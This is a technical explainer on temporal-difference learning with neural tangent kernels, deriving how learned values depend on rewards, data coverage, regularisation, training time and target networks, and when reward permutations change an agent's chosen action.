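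In *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Bordelon, Masset and colleagues state this result for linear TD learning, where the value of a state is a weighted sum of fixed features. This covers an infinitely wide network, whose features are its initial gradients. When there are more features than states (the overparameterised case), they obtain the values KK⁻¹(I − γΠ)⁻¹r, where K holds the inner products of the features, so K cancels. Their equation for the fixed point also contains the share of time the agent spends in each state, but these shares cancel too, as long as none is zero. In *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (2024), Che, Xiao and colleagues point out that this is useful in practice, because data from a different policy need no correction for how often that policy visited each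 state.

The values are exact only for the transitions in the data. If the environment is random, each row of Π holds observed frequencies once repeats are merged. Suppose a state is equally likely to lead to a state worth 10 or one worth 0, but the data contain seven moves to the first and three to the second. With γ = 0.9, the network adds 6.3 to the immediate reward instead of 4.5. Che and colleagues bound this sampling error. Their bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples of the rarest pair, so halving the bound takes about four times as many samples of that pair.

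The other requirement, an invertible Θ(X, X), is easier to meet. Zanger and colleagues note that it holds, for example, if the inputs are distinct points on the unit sphere and the activation function is not a polynomial.

### Too few features, or a penalty on the weights

Bordelon and colleagues contrast this with the underparameterised case, where there are fewer features than states. Let Ψ have one column of features for each state, and let D be the diagonal matrix of the shares of time. The TD fixed point is then

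w = [Ψ D Ψᵀ − γ Ψ D Π Ψᵀ]⁻¹ Ψ D r,  V = Ψᵀ w

Ψ can no longer represent every value function, and neither the features nor the shares cancel. The values are still linear in the reward, but they have what Bordelon and colleagues call an "irreducible value error", which more training can't remove.

The two-state chain with a single feature shows how large this error can be. Let the feature be 1 in A and 2 in B, so that V(A) = w and V(B) = 2w. If a share p of the data comes from A, the formula becomes

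w = [p r(A) + 2(1 − p) r(B)] / (0.4 − 1.2p)

With rewards of 2 and 1, the exact values are 11 and 10. The fixed point gives:

| Share of data from A | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 25 |
| 33⅓% | no solution | no solution |

Every row has the same environment, policy and rewards. Che and colleagues use a chain of this shape to show that an underparameterised fixed point may not exist for some data distributions. With two independent features, the values in the table would be 11 and 10 for any share strictly between 0 and 100%.

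A model's features can also be linearly dependent, in which case several weight vectors solve the fixed-point equation. *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2024) proves that all these solutions give the same value estimates.

The low-rank case may also arise in large networks. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) found that the rank of a value network's learned features tends to fall as bootstrapped training goes on. This cannot happen with a fixed kernel, but in a finite network that learns features, the falling rank could undo the cancellation even if the network has far more parameters than data points.

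A ridge penalty also keeps the kernel in the formula. It adds ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which pulls the parameters back towards their starting point θ₀. In the derivation of M, this adds a term −λc to the equation for c, and so replaces Δ with Δ + λI:

E[f∞(x)] = Θ(x, X) [Θ(X, X) + λI − γ Θ(X′, X)]⁻¹ r

Taylor and Parr's regularised formula takes this form when Σ = λI. Under full coverage, the values on the data become

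[I − γΠ + λ Θ(X, X)⁻¹]⁻¹ r

and the kernel survives in the last term. For the chain with a kernel value of 0.5 between A and B and λ = 0.1, the result is

V(A) = 1.17 r(A) + 4.83 r(B)

V(B) = 0.33 r(A) + 5.67 r(B)

With rewards of 2 in A and 1 in B, and a kernel value of 0.5 between the two states, V(A) is 7.2 and V(B) is 6.3, instead of 11 and 10. If the kernel value between A and B is 0, as in a table, they are 5.9 and 5. The kernel value of 0.5 gives the reward in A some weight in V(B), although an agent in B never returns to A.

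Bootstrapping amplifies the penalty, so a penalty of 0.1 matters even when the kernel values are 1. In the table, V(B) = r(B)/(1 − γ + λ), so the penalty has the same effect on V(B) as lowering the discount from 0.9 to 0.8. The penalty is negligible only if λ is small compared with 1 − γ.

### States that the agent has not visited

Even without a penalty, the kernel matters at any pair x outside the data. Under full coverage, the mean value there is

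E[f∞(x)] = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ V,  where V = (I − γΠ)⁻¹ r

This is ordinary kernel regression with the exact values as labels. The dynamics determine V, and the kernel determines how to interpolate it. State C from the earlier example had regression weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, so its value is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.8, as before. Swapping the kernel values 0.6 and 0.9 would make C more similar to B, giving weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and a value of 10.2.

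The weights need not be positive or add up to 1. For example, if a state D has kernel value 1 with itself, 0.1 with A and 0 with B, its regression weights are about 0.13 on A and −0.07 on B. The second weight is negative because A and B resemble each other, and the formula corrects for the part of A that D does not share. The value at D is 0.8, although both states in the data are worth at least 10.

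When an input has little in common with the data, its mean value stays close to zero, where it was before training. Whether zero is high or low compared with the other values depends on the rewards. If the rewards in the chain were −2 and −1, the values of A and B would be −11 and −10, and D, at −0.8, would appear far better than either.

Errors in V carry over to unvisited states through the same weights. The sampling bound of Che and colleagues accounts for this with a factor equal to the largest sum of absolute regression weights at any state-action pair. For C that sum is 1. The sum can be much larger if the training inputs are nearly identical and the kernel extrapolates from small differences between them.

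### When the next state is missing from the data

The cancellation fails on the data themselves if some next pair never appears as a starting pair. There is then no row of Θ(X, X) to select. Define instead

W = Θ(X′, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

Since Θ(X′, X) = WΘ(X, X) by definition, the same algebra as before gives the values on the data as

(I − γW)⁻¹ r

W replaces the transition matrix. Each row holds the regression weights for one next pair. If that pair is in the data, the row has a single 1, as in Π. Otherwise, the row spreads weight over the training inputs according to the kernel. W is therefore the transition matrix of Taylor and Parr's kernel-regression model, restricted to the data.

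*Understanding and Leveraging Overparameterization in Recursive Value Estimation* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) derives the same matrix for overparameterised linear TD from the features of the observed states and the states that follow, and names it the core matrix. If all the weights start at zero and training converges, the solution gives the same (I − γW)⁻¹r on the data.

The smallest example has one transition, from x to an unseen x′, with reward r. Let the kernel value of x with itself be 1 and the kernel value between x and x′ be 0.8. W is then the single number 0.8. Every update that raises the estimate at x by 1 also raises the estimate at x′ by 0.8, and so raises the target by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Training stops when V(x) = r + 0.72 V(x), which gives

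V(x) = r / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 3.57r

In effect, the model predicts that the agent returns to x with probability 0.8 and otherwise stops earning rewards. Nothing in the data supports this prediction, which comes entirely from the similarity of the two inputs. With the same data and discount, other kernel values give other answers:

| Kernel value between x and x′ | Learned V(x) |
|---|---|
| 0 | r |
| 0.5 | 1.82r |
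| 0.8 | 3.57r |
| 1 | 10r |

Training also increases the variation in V(x) across networks, as it did with the earlier single transition. With a kernel value of 0.8 and the same assumption about the initial outputs, the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.9.

With several transitions, W may not be a possible transition matrix at all, because probabilities can't be negative and regression weights can. Suppose A leads to the unseen state D, and B still leads to itself. Using the weights for D from above, with γ = 0.9, the learned value at A is

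V(A) = 1.14 r(A) − 0.68 r(B)

A higher reward in B now lowers the value of A. This never happens with exact values, because their coefficients are discounted visit counts, which can't be negative. The value of B is still 10 r(B), because an agent in B never reaches the gap in the data. In general, a missing next state distorts only the values of states that lead to it, but those values can then depend on rewards anywhere in the data.

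Xiao and colleagues illustrate the problem with two transitions and three features. As the features of the two starting states become nearly parallel, the weights for one of the next states approach 0.71 and −1.71. Che and colleagues observe that if the absolute weights in each row of W sum to at most 1, the predicted next value cannot exceed the largest value on the data in magnitude. This limits how wrong the values can become, but it does not make W an accurate model.

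Because the Bellman equations no longer determine the values, the choice of learning algorithm affects them too. Xiao and colleagues compared TD learning with residual minimisation, which is gradient descent on the full squared Bellman error. When started from zero, each method reaches the smallest weight vector that satisfies the observed Bellman equations and lies in the span of certain vectors. For TD learning, these are the features of the starting states, while for residual minimisation they are the differences between those features and the discounted features of the next states. Under full coverage, the two spans are the same because I − γΠ is invertible, so the methods agree everywhere. When a next state is missing from the starting states, they generally differ, as in the single-transition example, where TD learning gave 1.82r and residual minimisation gave 0.60r.

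This seems to matter in deep networks as well. Xiao and colleagues trained agents on fixed data from randomly initialised policies in four control tasks. They added two penalties to residual minimisation, one on the part of the last layer's weights outside the span of the observed features and one on overlap between features. This fully closed the gap to TD learning on two of the tasks, Acrobot and Reacher. The networks' features changed during training, so the result supports the linear analysis only indirectly.

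Most missing successors arise when the policy being evaluated differs from the one that collected the data. In one long trajectory under the evaluated policy, each next pair is the starting pair of the following step, so only the last transition can have a missing successor. A complete episode has none, because the value after its end is zero by definition. Zanger and colleagues give the example of a chain of states where the data contain only action a, but the evaluated policy takes action b in the third state. In a tabular value function, the estimate for b in that state stays at its random initial value, and the estimates for the two earlier states depend on it through bootstrapping.

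Zanger and colleagues also tested a larger case in which an agent must find a door of a given colour in a grid. The data came from a policy that was expert at most tasks but systematically failed at some, such as opening doors on the north wall. To improve on it, the trained agents had to choose actions that were missing from the data. Before each attempt, an agent could reject some of the tasks. On the largest grids, a standard agent that rejected tasks at random had an average return of 3.39, while their agent, which rejected the tasks with the most uncertain values, reached 6.72. They conclude that the learned values did not generalise well enough to make up for the lack of uncertainty estimates.

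Reweighting recorded actions can sometimes restore coverage without more data. Che and colleagues take the next actions from the recorded trajectories rather than drawing them from the evaluated policy. They weight each action by how much more or less likely the evaluated policy is to take it than the policy that collected the data. The targets then contain only observed state-action pairs, except at the end of a truncated trajectory, which needs a separate adjustment. The weighting cannot help with actions missing from the data.

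### Rewards that the agent has never observed

In the single-transition example, the learned value of x is 3.57r regardless of what happens after x′. With r = 1, if the next step ends the episode, the true value of x is 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91 when that step gives a reward of 100 and −89 when it gives −100, but the network learns 3.57 in both cases.

This follows because M has one column for each observed transition. A reward the agent has never observed has no column, so changing it has no effect on any learned value. A kernel can spread the influence of an observed reward to states the agent has never visited, but it cannot add a reward that is missing from r. If the agent later takes the step from x′ and receives the 100, M gains a column for that reward, coverage becomes complete, and V(x) becomes 91 for any invertible kernel.

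The same holds for permutations. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent has observed only the first outcome. The six orderings in the orbit produce only three different sets of learned values, because swapping the two unobserved rewards changes nothing. Swapping the observed reward with an unobserved one does change the values, but only because the observed outcome now has a different reward.

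An agent that is given the reward function in advance is in a different position. Duan and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that the reward is known at every state, and their estimator shrinks the value function towards the reward instead of towards zero. Applied to the single transition above, with almost no regularisation, their equation gives

V(x) = r(x) + 3.21 r(x′)

The reward at x′ now has a large weight, although the agent has never acted there. Rewards further along still have no weight, because no transition in the data leads to them.

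## How do training time and instability change the map?

The map M gives the values that training converges to. Engineers often stop before convergence, and for some kernels and datasets the values grow without limit instead of converging. In both cases, the kernel affects the learned values even under full coverage.

### The map after a limited time

Assume full coverage, with transitions in the data at their true frequencies, so that Π is the true transition matrix P. Write K for Θ(X, X) and let all estimates start at zero. Lyle and colleagues give the learning equation for this case:

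dV/dt = K [r − (I − γP) V]

Let V∞ = (I − γP)⁻¹ r be the exact values. Replacing r with (I − γP)V∞ shows that the error V − V∞ changes at the rate −K(I − γP)(V − V∞). At time t the error is therefore exp(−tK(I − γP)) times its starting value, −V∞. Here exp is the matrix exponential, the series I + Z + Z²/2 + Z³/6 + ⋯ for a matrix Z. It follows that V(t) = M(t) r, with

M(t) = [I − exp(−tK(I − γP))] (I − γP)⁻¹

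For small t, the series gives

M(t) = tK − ½t² K(I − γP)K + ⋯

The first term contains neither the transitions nor the discount, so early in training each value is just a sum of rewards weighted by the kernel. Transitions first appear in the second term.

In the two-state chain with a kernel value of 0.5 between A and B, the formula gives these values:

| Training time t | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
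| 0.1 | 0.10 r(A) + 0.05 r(B) | 0.05 r(A) + 0.10 r(B) |
| 1 | 0.76 r(A) + 0.64 r(B) | 0.36 r(A) + 1.03 r(B) |
| 5 | 1.48 r(A) + 3.80 r(B) | 0.56 r(A) + 4.72 r(B) |
| 20 | 1.07 r(A) + 8.43 r(B) | 0.07 r(A) + 9.43 r(B) |
| End of training | r(A) + 9 r(B) | 10 r(B) |

One unit of time is 1/η gradient steps, where η is the small learning rate. At t = 0.1, the weights are almost exactly a tenth of the kernel values, and V(A) depends more on the reward in A than on the reward in B. By the end of training, the reward in B has nine times the weight of the reward in A in V(A). Meanwhile, the weight of r(A) in V(B) rises to about 0.6 and then falls back to zero, because the kernel spreads the reward in A to B before bootstrapping corrects the mistake.

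After any fixed training time, the values are linear in the rewards. This is no longer true if training continues until the TD errors fall below a threshold, because larger rewards then lead to longer training. Nonzero initial values add an offset of exp(−tK(I − γP)) f₀(X), which fades as training continues.

Lyle and colleagues show that the change in value of a state outside the data is, at any moment, the kernel regression of the changes on the data. If all values start at zero, the value of state C from the earlier example is therefore 0.8 V(A) + 0.2 V(B) throughout training, not only at the end.

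### Which parts of the value function come first?

A table has K = I, so only the transitions determine the speed of learning. Suppose v is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ, meaning that Pv = λv. If P has a full set of real eigenvectors, Lyle and colleagues show that the part of the error along v shrinks as

exp(−t(1 − γλ))

With γ = 0.9, the rate is 0.1 for λ = 1 and 1.9 for λ = −1. An eigenvector with λ = 1 has the same value in each state as its average value one step later, while one with λ = −1 changes sign at every step. Lyle and colleagues call a value function smooth if its value changes little, on average, from one state to the next, so tabular TD learning fits the smoothest parts of the value function last.

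Two states that lead to each other show both extremes of λ. If A gives a reward of 2 and B gives 1, the exact values average 15 and differ by 0.53. The average corresponds to λ = 1 and the difference to λ = −1. At t = 1, the average has reached only 1.4, while the difference is already 0.45. Both initially grow at the same rate relative to the average and difference of the rewards. But the exact average value is 10 times the average reward, while the exact difference is only 0.53 times the reward difference, so the average takes much longer to approach its exact value.

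Bootstrapping causes this imbalance. If the agent instead regressed a tabular value function on the true values, as Monte Carlo methods do with observed returns, every part of the error would shrink at the same rate. The TD loss weights the squared error in each direction in proportion to (1 − γλ)², which is 0.01 for the average and 3.61 for the difference. A large error in the average value therefore adds very little to the loss.

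A smooth kernel has the opposite effect. In ordinary regression, the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ shrinks with training time t as exp(−μt). Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) explain in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* that for standard networks, the large eigenvalues belong to functions that vary slowly across the inputs, so these networks fit broad trends first and fine detail much later.

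For the alternating pair, the two effects multiply. If each state has kernel value 1 with itself and k with the other, the average has the kernel eigenvalue 1 + k and the difference has 1 − k. With γ = 0.9, the rates are:

| Kernel value k between A and B | Rate for the average | Rate for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.199 | 0.019 |

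The kernel exactly offsets the effect of bootstrapping when k equals γ. With a smoother kernel than that, the average comes first.

Each rate here is the product of an eigenvalue of K and an eigenvalue of I − γP only because K and P have the same eigenvectors. If B's kernel value with itself is 2 instead of 1, with k = 0.5, the rates become 0.17 and 1.93, and neither is such a product. Lyle and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of K(I − γP) generally have no closed form in terms of the eigenvalues of K and I − γP.

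A more basic mismatch is that the two matrices measure closeness differently. States are close under P if the agent moves between them, but under a neural kernel they are usually close if their inputs look alike. Lyle and colleagues give the example of a door between two levels of a video game, where the frames before and after the door are one step apart but may look completely different.

The kernel's slow directions can matter a lot when training time is limited. Yang and colleagues built a toy problem with states between 0 and 1, two actions and random piecewise-linear transitions. A four-layer network trained by repeated Q-learning fits for 400 epochs (passes through the data) badly underfitted the optimal values. It also underfitted when trained directly on the true values, so bootstrapping was not the cause. A twelve-layer network didn't fix the underfitting, but training the original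 network for 2,000 epochs did.

Stopping early also affects states outside the data. In ordinary regression, it often helps keep the smooth trend and leave out the noise. In TD learning, however, the smooth part of the value function appears in the targets only after many rounds of bootstrapping. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the information a smooth kernel could best generalise from becomes available only late in training.

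### When training never reaches the map

Without full coverage, the same derivation gives the map at time t as

M(t) = Θ(X_T, X) [I − exp(−tΔ)] Δ⁻¹,  where Δ = Θ(X, X) − γΘ(X′, X)

The exponential vanishes when every eigenvalue of Δ has a positive real part, as required earlier. If an eigenvalue is zero, the final map does not exist. If an eigenvalue has a negative real part, the formula for the final map may still give an answer, but training moves away from it for almost any reward vector.

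In the earlier example with one transition from x to an unseen x′, suppose the kernel value between them is 1.2 instead of 0.8. An update that raises the estimate at x by 1 now raises the target by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the gap widens. Here Δ = −0.08, and the formula for the final value gives −12.5r. Starting from zero, the network learns

V(x) = r (e^(0.08t) − 1) / 0.08

which is 15r at t = 10 and 670r at t = 50. If the reward is positive, the estimate grows without limit, while the supposed final value is negative. At every finite time the estimate is still linear in r, but in a real network such growth would eventually change the kernel.

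A kernel value of 1.2 requires x′ to have a longer gradient vector than x. Scaling all inputs to the same length prevents this in a fully connected network, because no kernel value can then exceed an input's kernel value with itself. With several transitions, however, the regression weights can still add up to more than 1 in absolute value, as some of the earlier ones did.

Lyle and colleagues describe the general case in a theorem about training on only some states. The TD errors on the trained states determine how all the values change, including those of untrained states. When an untrained state serves as a bootstrap target, its value in turn alters the TD errors. In their example, they trained 40 of the 50 states in a ring. At γ = 0.99, TD learning with a long-range kernel diverged, but regression on the true returns with the same kernel did not.

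Full coverage removes this loop but doesn't guarantee convergence. In the chain from A to B, suppose the kernel value is 1 for A with itself, 4 for B with itself, and 1.8 between A and B. This is a valid kernel, and it resembles the earlier single-feature example, where B's feature was twice A's. The exact values are still the only solution, but the eigenvalues of K(I − γP) are −0.11 ± 0.25i, so the estimates oscillate around the exact values with growing amplitude.

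How often each state appears in the data now affects training, although it doesn't affect the solution. If D is the diagonal matrix of each state's share of the data, K(I − γP) becomes KD(I − γP). In this example, training converges if less than about 39% of the data comes from A. Under the policy's own stationary distribution, D(I − γP) is positive definite, so if K is also positive definite, all eigenvalues of KD(I − γP) have positive real parts. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that on-policy linear TD is stable even if the features are linearly dependent.

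A further result covers nearly on-policy data from reversible chains, in which every move is as frequent in the long run as the opposite move. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves convergence if γ < 2/(c + 1), where c bounds the factor by which the weights of transitions in the data differ from their on-policy weights. This limits c to about 1.22 for γ = 0.9 and about 1.02 for γ = 0.99.

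### A condition that guarantees convergence

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, looked for conditions on the kernel under which an update is a contraction. This means that it reduces the largest difference between any two value functions by at least a fixed factor, so that repeated updates have a single limit. Let ρᵢ be the share of the data from pair i, and α the learning rate. With a fixed kernel, the update is a contraction if, for every i,

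α Kᵢᵢ ρᵢ < 1

(1 + γ) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Kᵢⱼ| ρⱼ < (1 − γ) Kᵢᵢ ρᵢ

The first condition prevents overshooting. The right-hand side of the second measures how much an update at pair i reduces the difference there, and the left-hand side measures how much updates at all other pairs could increase it. Yang and colleagues restate the conditions with 2η in place of α because their loss lacks the factor of ½. The result also covers Q-learning, in which the target uses the highest-valued next action.

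The second condition is very strict. The weighted sum of the off-diagonal kernel values must stay below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of the diagonal term, which is 5.3% for γ = 0.9 and 0.5% for γ = 0.99. With 1,000 other pairs, all equally common in the data, their average kernel value at γ = 0.99 must be below 0.0005% of the diagonal. Yang and colleagues plotted the kernels of standard networks with two common activation functions and found large off-diagonal values in both.

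But the condition is sufficient for convergence, not necessary. In the two-state chain with equal data from A and B, it allows a kernel value of only 0.053 between them, while training converges for any value from 0 up to 1, provided each state has kernel value 1 with itself. Achiam and colleagues call the condition "extremely restrictive" and doubt that it can explain why linear TD learning usually works.

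Wu and colleagues show that when linear TD has a unique solution, it converges for some learning rate if and only if all the eigenvalues have positive real parts. It then converges for exactly the learning rates below the smallest value of 2 Re(λ)/|λ|² over the eigenvalues λ. For the chain with a kernel value of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.15, so the limit is 4.

One way to avoid instability is to change the kernel. Achiam and colleagues multiplied the TD errors in each batch by the inverse of the batch's kernel matrix, which makes the updates on that batch resemble tabular updates. Without target networks, their agents performed near or above the then state of the art on standard simulated control tasks. Yang and colleagues made the kernel more local by passing the inputs through learned sine functions. Their agents then performed well on several tasks without a target network. Both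 results concern finite networks whose kernels change during training.

### What target networks repair

A target network is a frozen copy of the value network that supplies the bootstrapped targets. After a set number of steps, the algorithm refreshes it with the current parameters. If the network fits each set of targets fully before the next refresh, every round is an ordinary kernel regression. With W as the matrix of regression weights for the next pairs, the values on the data follow

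Vₙ₊₁ = r + γW Vₙ

If the values start at zero, the map after n rounds is I + γW + ⋯ + γⁿ⁻¹Wⁿ⁻¹. Under full coverage, W is the transition matrix, so the kernel does not affect the values on the data, even before training ends. The values after n rounds are exactly the sum of discounted rewards over the next n steps. In the chain, two rounds give V(A) = r(A) + 0.9 r(B), with none of the smoothing in the earlier table.

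Che and colleagues proved that combining a target network with an overparameterised linear model gives convergence if some sub-multiplicative matrix norm of W is at most 1. In a sub-multiplicative norm, the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. One such norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in a row. With full coverage that sum is 1, so there is always a learning rate and a refresh interval that give convergence. For the chain that diverged under full coverage, their formula gives a refresh interval of at least 105 steps at a learning rate of 0.4.

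Neither overparameterisation nor a target network is enough by itself to stabilise off-policy TD learning. Che and colleagues tested this on Baird's counterexample, a standard small problem on which off-policy TD diverges. In an overparameterised version, the error under plain TD grew by about 12% per update in the long run. With a target network, it shrank by about 0.4% per update, roughly 200 times as fast as under residual minimisation.

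Their theorem does not cover the transition with kernel weight 1.2, and a target network does not help there. Each round multiplies the previous estimate by 1.08 and adds r, so the estimates still grow without limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise states that in linear off-policy learning generally, target networks change how training proceeds but not where it ends up, and do not make it converge when the underlying update fails to contract.

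Wu and colleagues found that target networks can make learning diverge where plain TD would converge. When the solution is unique, fully fitted targets converge only if every eigenvalue of γW is smaller than 1 in magnitude. Plain TD has a different condition, and neither implies the other. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the features of x′ are those of x multiplied by −1.2, plain TD converges to r/2.08, or about 0.48r. With fully fitted targets, each round multiplies the previous estimate by −1.08 and adds r, so the estimates swing ever more widely.

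| Example, with γ = 0.9 | Plain TD | Fully fitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| One transition, kernel weight 0.8 | Converges to 3.57r | Converges to 3.57r |
| One transition, kernel weight 1.2 | Diverges | Diverges |
| One transition, kernel weight −1.2 | Converges to 0.48r | Diverges |
| Full coverage, kernel values 1, 4 and 1.8 | Diverges | Converges to exact values |

In the third case, refreshing the target more often than about every 3.3 units of training time restores convergence. This fits a theorem of Wu and colleagues that if plain TD is stable, TD with any finite number of steps per target also converges with a small enough learning rate. They also correct earlier convergence conditions for overparameterised TD without a target network, including those of Che and colleagues.

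*Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) proves that learning with a target network converges even when the data omit some state-action pairs, as long as the data cover the feature directions that matter under the evaluated policy.

It is less clear how far these results extend to deep networks. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) proves convergence for non-linear models with off-policy data, under mild regularity conditions and with a well-tuned refresh interval. But Wu and colleagues warn that taking more steps per target can cause divergence when features are linearly dependent. Overparameterised models can avoid this problem, but a finite network whose features have lost rank may still diverge.

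A target network can stabilise training but still leave the values far from their final level. On their toy problem, Yang and colleagues found that values learned with a target network had a large constant error, which disappeared when they removed the network. The linear analysis suggests this may be because a constant error has λ = 1, so under full coverage each refresh of the target network only multiplies the error by γ. At γ = 0.99, halving it takes 69 refreshes.

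## Which permutations of the reward change the chosen action?

An agent uses its learned values only to compare actions. Permuting the rewards nearly always changes the values, but it changes the chosen action only if a different action then has the highest value. For two actions under a fixed policy, whether this happens depends on the sign of one inner product. This result follows from the formulas for the map M in a few lines of algebra, but no published paper appears to derive it, and nobody seems to have tested it on trained networks.

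### The decision vector

Take two actions in the same state, and let M(x₁) and M(x₂) be their rows of the reward-to-value map. The decision vector is the difference between the rows:

d = M(x₁) − M(x₂)

The mean value of the first action exceeds that of the second by d·r, so the agent prefers the first action if d·r is positive and the second if it is negative. M has one column for each observed transition. If rewards depend only on the state, transitions from the same state share a reward, so their columns can be added to give d one entry per state.

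Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to a state L, where it stays forever, or right to a state R₁, which leads after one step to R₂, where it stays forever. With γ = 0.9 and exact values,

d·r = 9 r(L) − 0.9 r(R₁) − 8.1 r(R₂)

The reward at the fork itself has a weight of zero, because the agent collects it either way. Placing rewards of 10, 5 and 0 on the other three states gives:

| r(L) | r(R₁) | r(R₂) | d·r | Choice |
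|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 85.5 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 49.5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 36 | Left |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | −36 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | −49.5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | −85.5 | Right |

Starting from the first row, swapping the rewards of L and R₂ reverses the choice. Swapping those of L and R₁ does not, although L then pays half as much as R₁. In general, swapping the rewards of states i and j changes d·r by

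−(dᵢ − dⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The swap therefore reverses a preference for the first action exactly when (dᵢ − dⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ) is greater than d·r. For a given difference in reward, the swap's effect is proportional to the difference in weight.

If dᵢ = dⱼ, the swap does not affect the comparison, whatever the rewards are. Neither does any permutation that moves rewards only among states with equal entries in d. States that neither action leads to have entries of zero under exact values, and so do states whose rewards the agent has never observed. With four such states, all 24 arrangements of their rewards lead to the same choice.

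Some permutations can give an exact tie, where d·r is zero. Pawlowski (2020) proved in *The fraction of an Sₙ-orbit on a hyperplane* that if the n rewards are all different and the entries of d are not all equal, at most 1/n of the permutations give a tie when n is odd, and at most 1/(n − 1) when n is even. With three states, the limit is two of the six permutations, which d = (1, −2, 1) reaches for rewards of 10, 5 and 0. With 101 states, the limit is below 1%.

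### When the values move with the rewards

The counting argument for Pac-Man worked because swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swapped their places in the ranking. A value network has the same property if the relabelling that permutes the rewards leaves both the dynamics and the kernel unchanged.

Let G be the permutation matrix of a relabelling of the states, so that Gr is the rearranged reward vector. The dynamics are unchanged if GP = PG, which means that the probability of moving from s to s′ equals the probability of moving between their relabelled versions. The kernel is unchanged if GK = KG. Under full coverage, the map M(t) from the previous section contains only sums, products, inverses and exponentials of K and P, and G commutes with all of these. It follows that

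M(t) G r = G M(t) r

Rearranging the rewards rearranges the values in the same way at every training time, not only at convergence. For state-action pairs, the relabelling must apply to actions as well as states, and it must leave the policy unchanged, since the policy is part of P. If the dataset lacks full coverage, it must also contain the relabelled version of every transition in it.

Most research on symmetry in reinforcement learning also assumes that the relabelling leaves the rewards unchanged. Under this assumption, Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances*, conclude that a policy with the same symmetry has an unchanged value function. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the corresponding result for optimal values. In the notation above, these results cover the case Gr = r, where GV = V. In retargeting,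 by contrast, the designer moves the rewards, and the values must move with them.

The two cases need different kernels. Cioba and colleagues average a kernel over all relabellings of one of its inputs, which forces the network to give a state and its relabelled version the same value. This loses nothing, because they assume the two states have the same rewards and prospects. Their agents learned much faster than agents with the ordinary kernel. But if this kernel treated death and the cherry as relabelled versions of each other, their rows of M would be identical and d would be zero, so no rearrangement of the rewards could make the agent prefer one to the other. Retargeting requires a kernel that stays the same when both inputs are relabelled together but changes when only one is.

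Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, showed when wide networks have such a kernel. Applying the same rotation or reflection to both inputs does not change the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network. They also proved that if a relabelling maps the training set to itself, the relabelling's permutation matrix commutes with any analytic function of the kernel matrix. In supervised learning, the setting they study, this is enough to make the average prediction symmetric at every training time and for every input, and TD learning adds only the condition on P.

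A single network doesn't have this symmetry because its random initial outputs differ between outcomes. Suppose that death, the cherry and the apple each end the episode, that K is the identity matrix, and that a network's initial outputs for them are 0.8, 0 and −0.5. At t = 0.05, even a reward of 10 has added only 0.49 to an estimate, so the network's estimate is highest for death under all six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0. In other networks, one of the fruits has the highest initial output, and each outcome is equally likely to have it. Turner and Tadepalli define retargetability in terms of the probability that training leads to an outcome, so the symmetry has to hold only for the distribution of trained networks. It does hold in the wide limit, provided the relabelling also leaves the covariance κ of the initial outputs unchanged.

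This kind of symmetry may not require infinite width. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves that in supervised learning, the average over networks is symmetric at finite width, under stochastic gradient descent and for a wide range of architectures. This holds because the distribution of initial weights already has the symmetry, and training on symmetric data preserves it. The same reasoning should apply to TD learning, though the paper does not cover it.

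The simplest network with full symmetry receives each state as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that state's position and 0 everywhere else. For inputs of length 1, St-Arnaud and colleagues write the limiting kernel of a network of rectified linear units as a function of the inner product alone. For one-hot vectors, this product is 1 for a state with itself and 0 for any two different states. If we scale the kernel to equal 1 for a state with itself, their formula gives 1/(2π), or about 0.16, for any two different states with one hidden layer, and about 0.23 with two. The network therefore generalises equally between all pairs of different states, and its kernel commutes with every permutation, including any that are symmetries of the dynamics.

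Kernels are less symmetric when networks receive images or sensor readings. Swapping two states leaves a fully connected network's kernel unchanged if their inputs have the same length and the same inner product with every other input. Two video frames will rarely meet this condition. Achiam and colleagues computed the kernels of randomly initialised networks on 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robots. They divided the average off-diagonal entry in each row by the diagonal entry, and found relatively low ratios for networks with sine activations. These ratios indicate how much a network generalises between pairs, but not how evenly, which is what the symmetry depends on.

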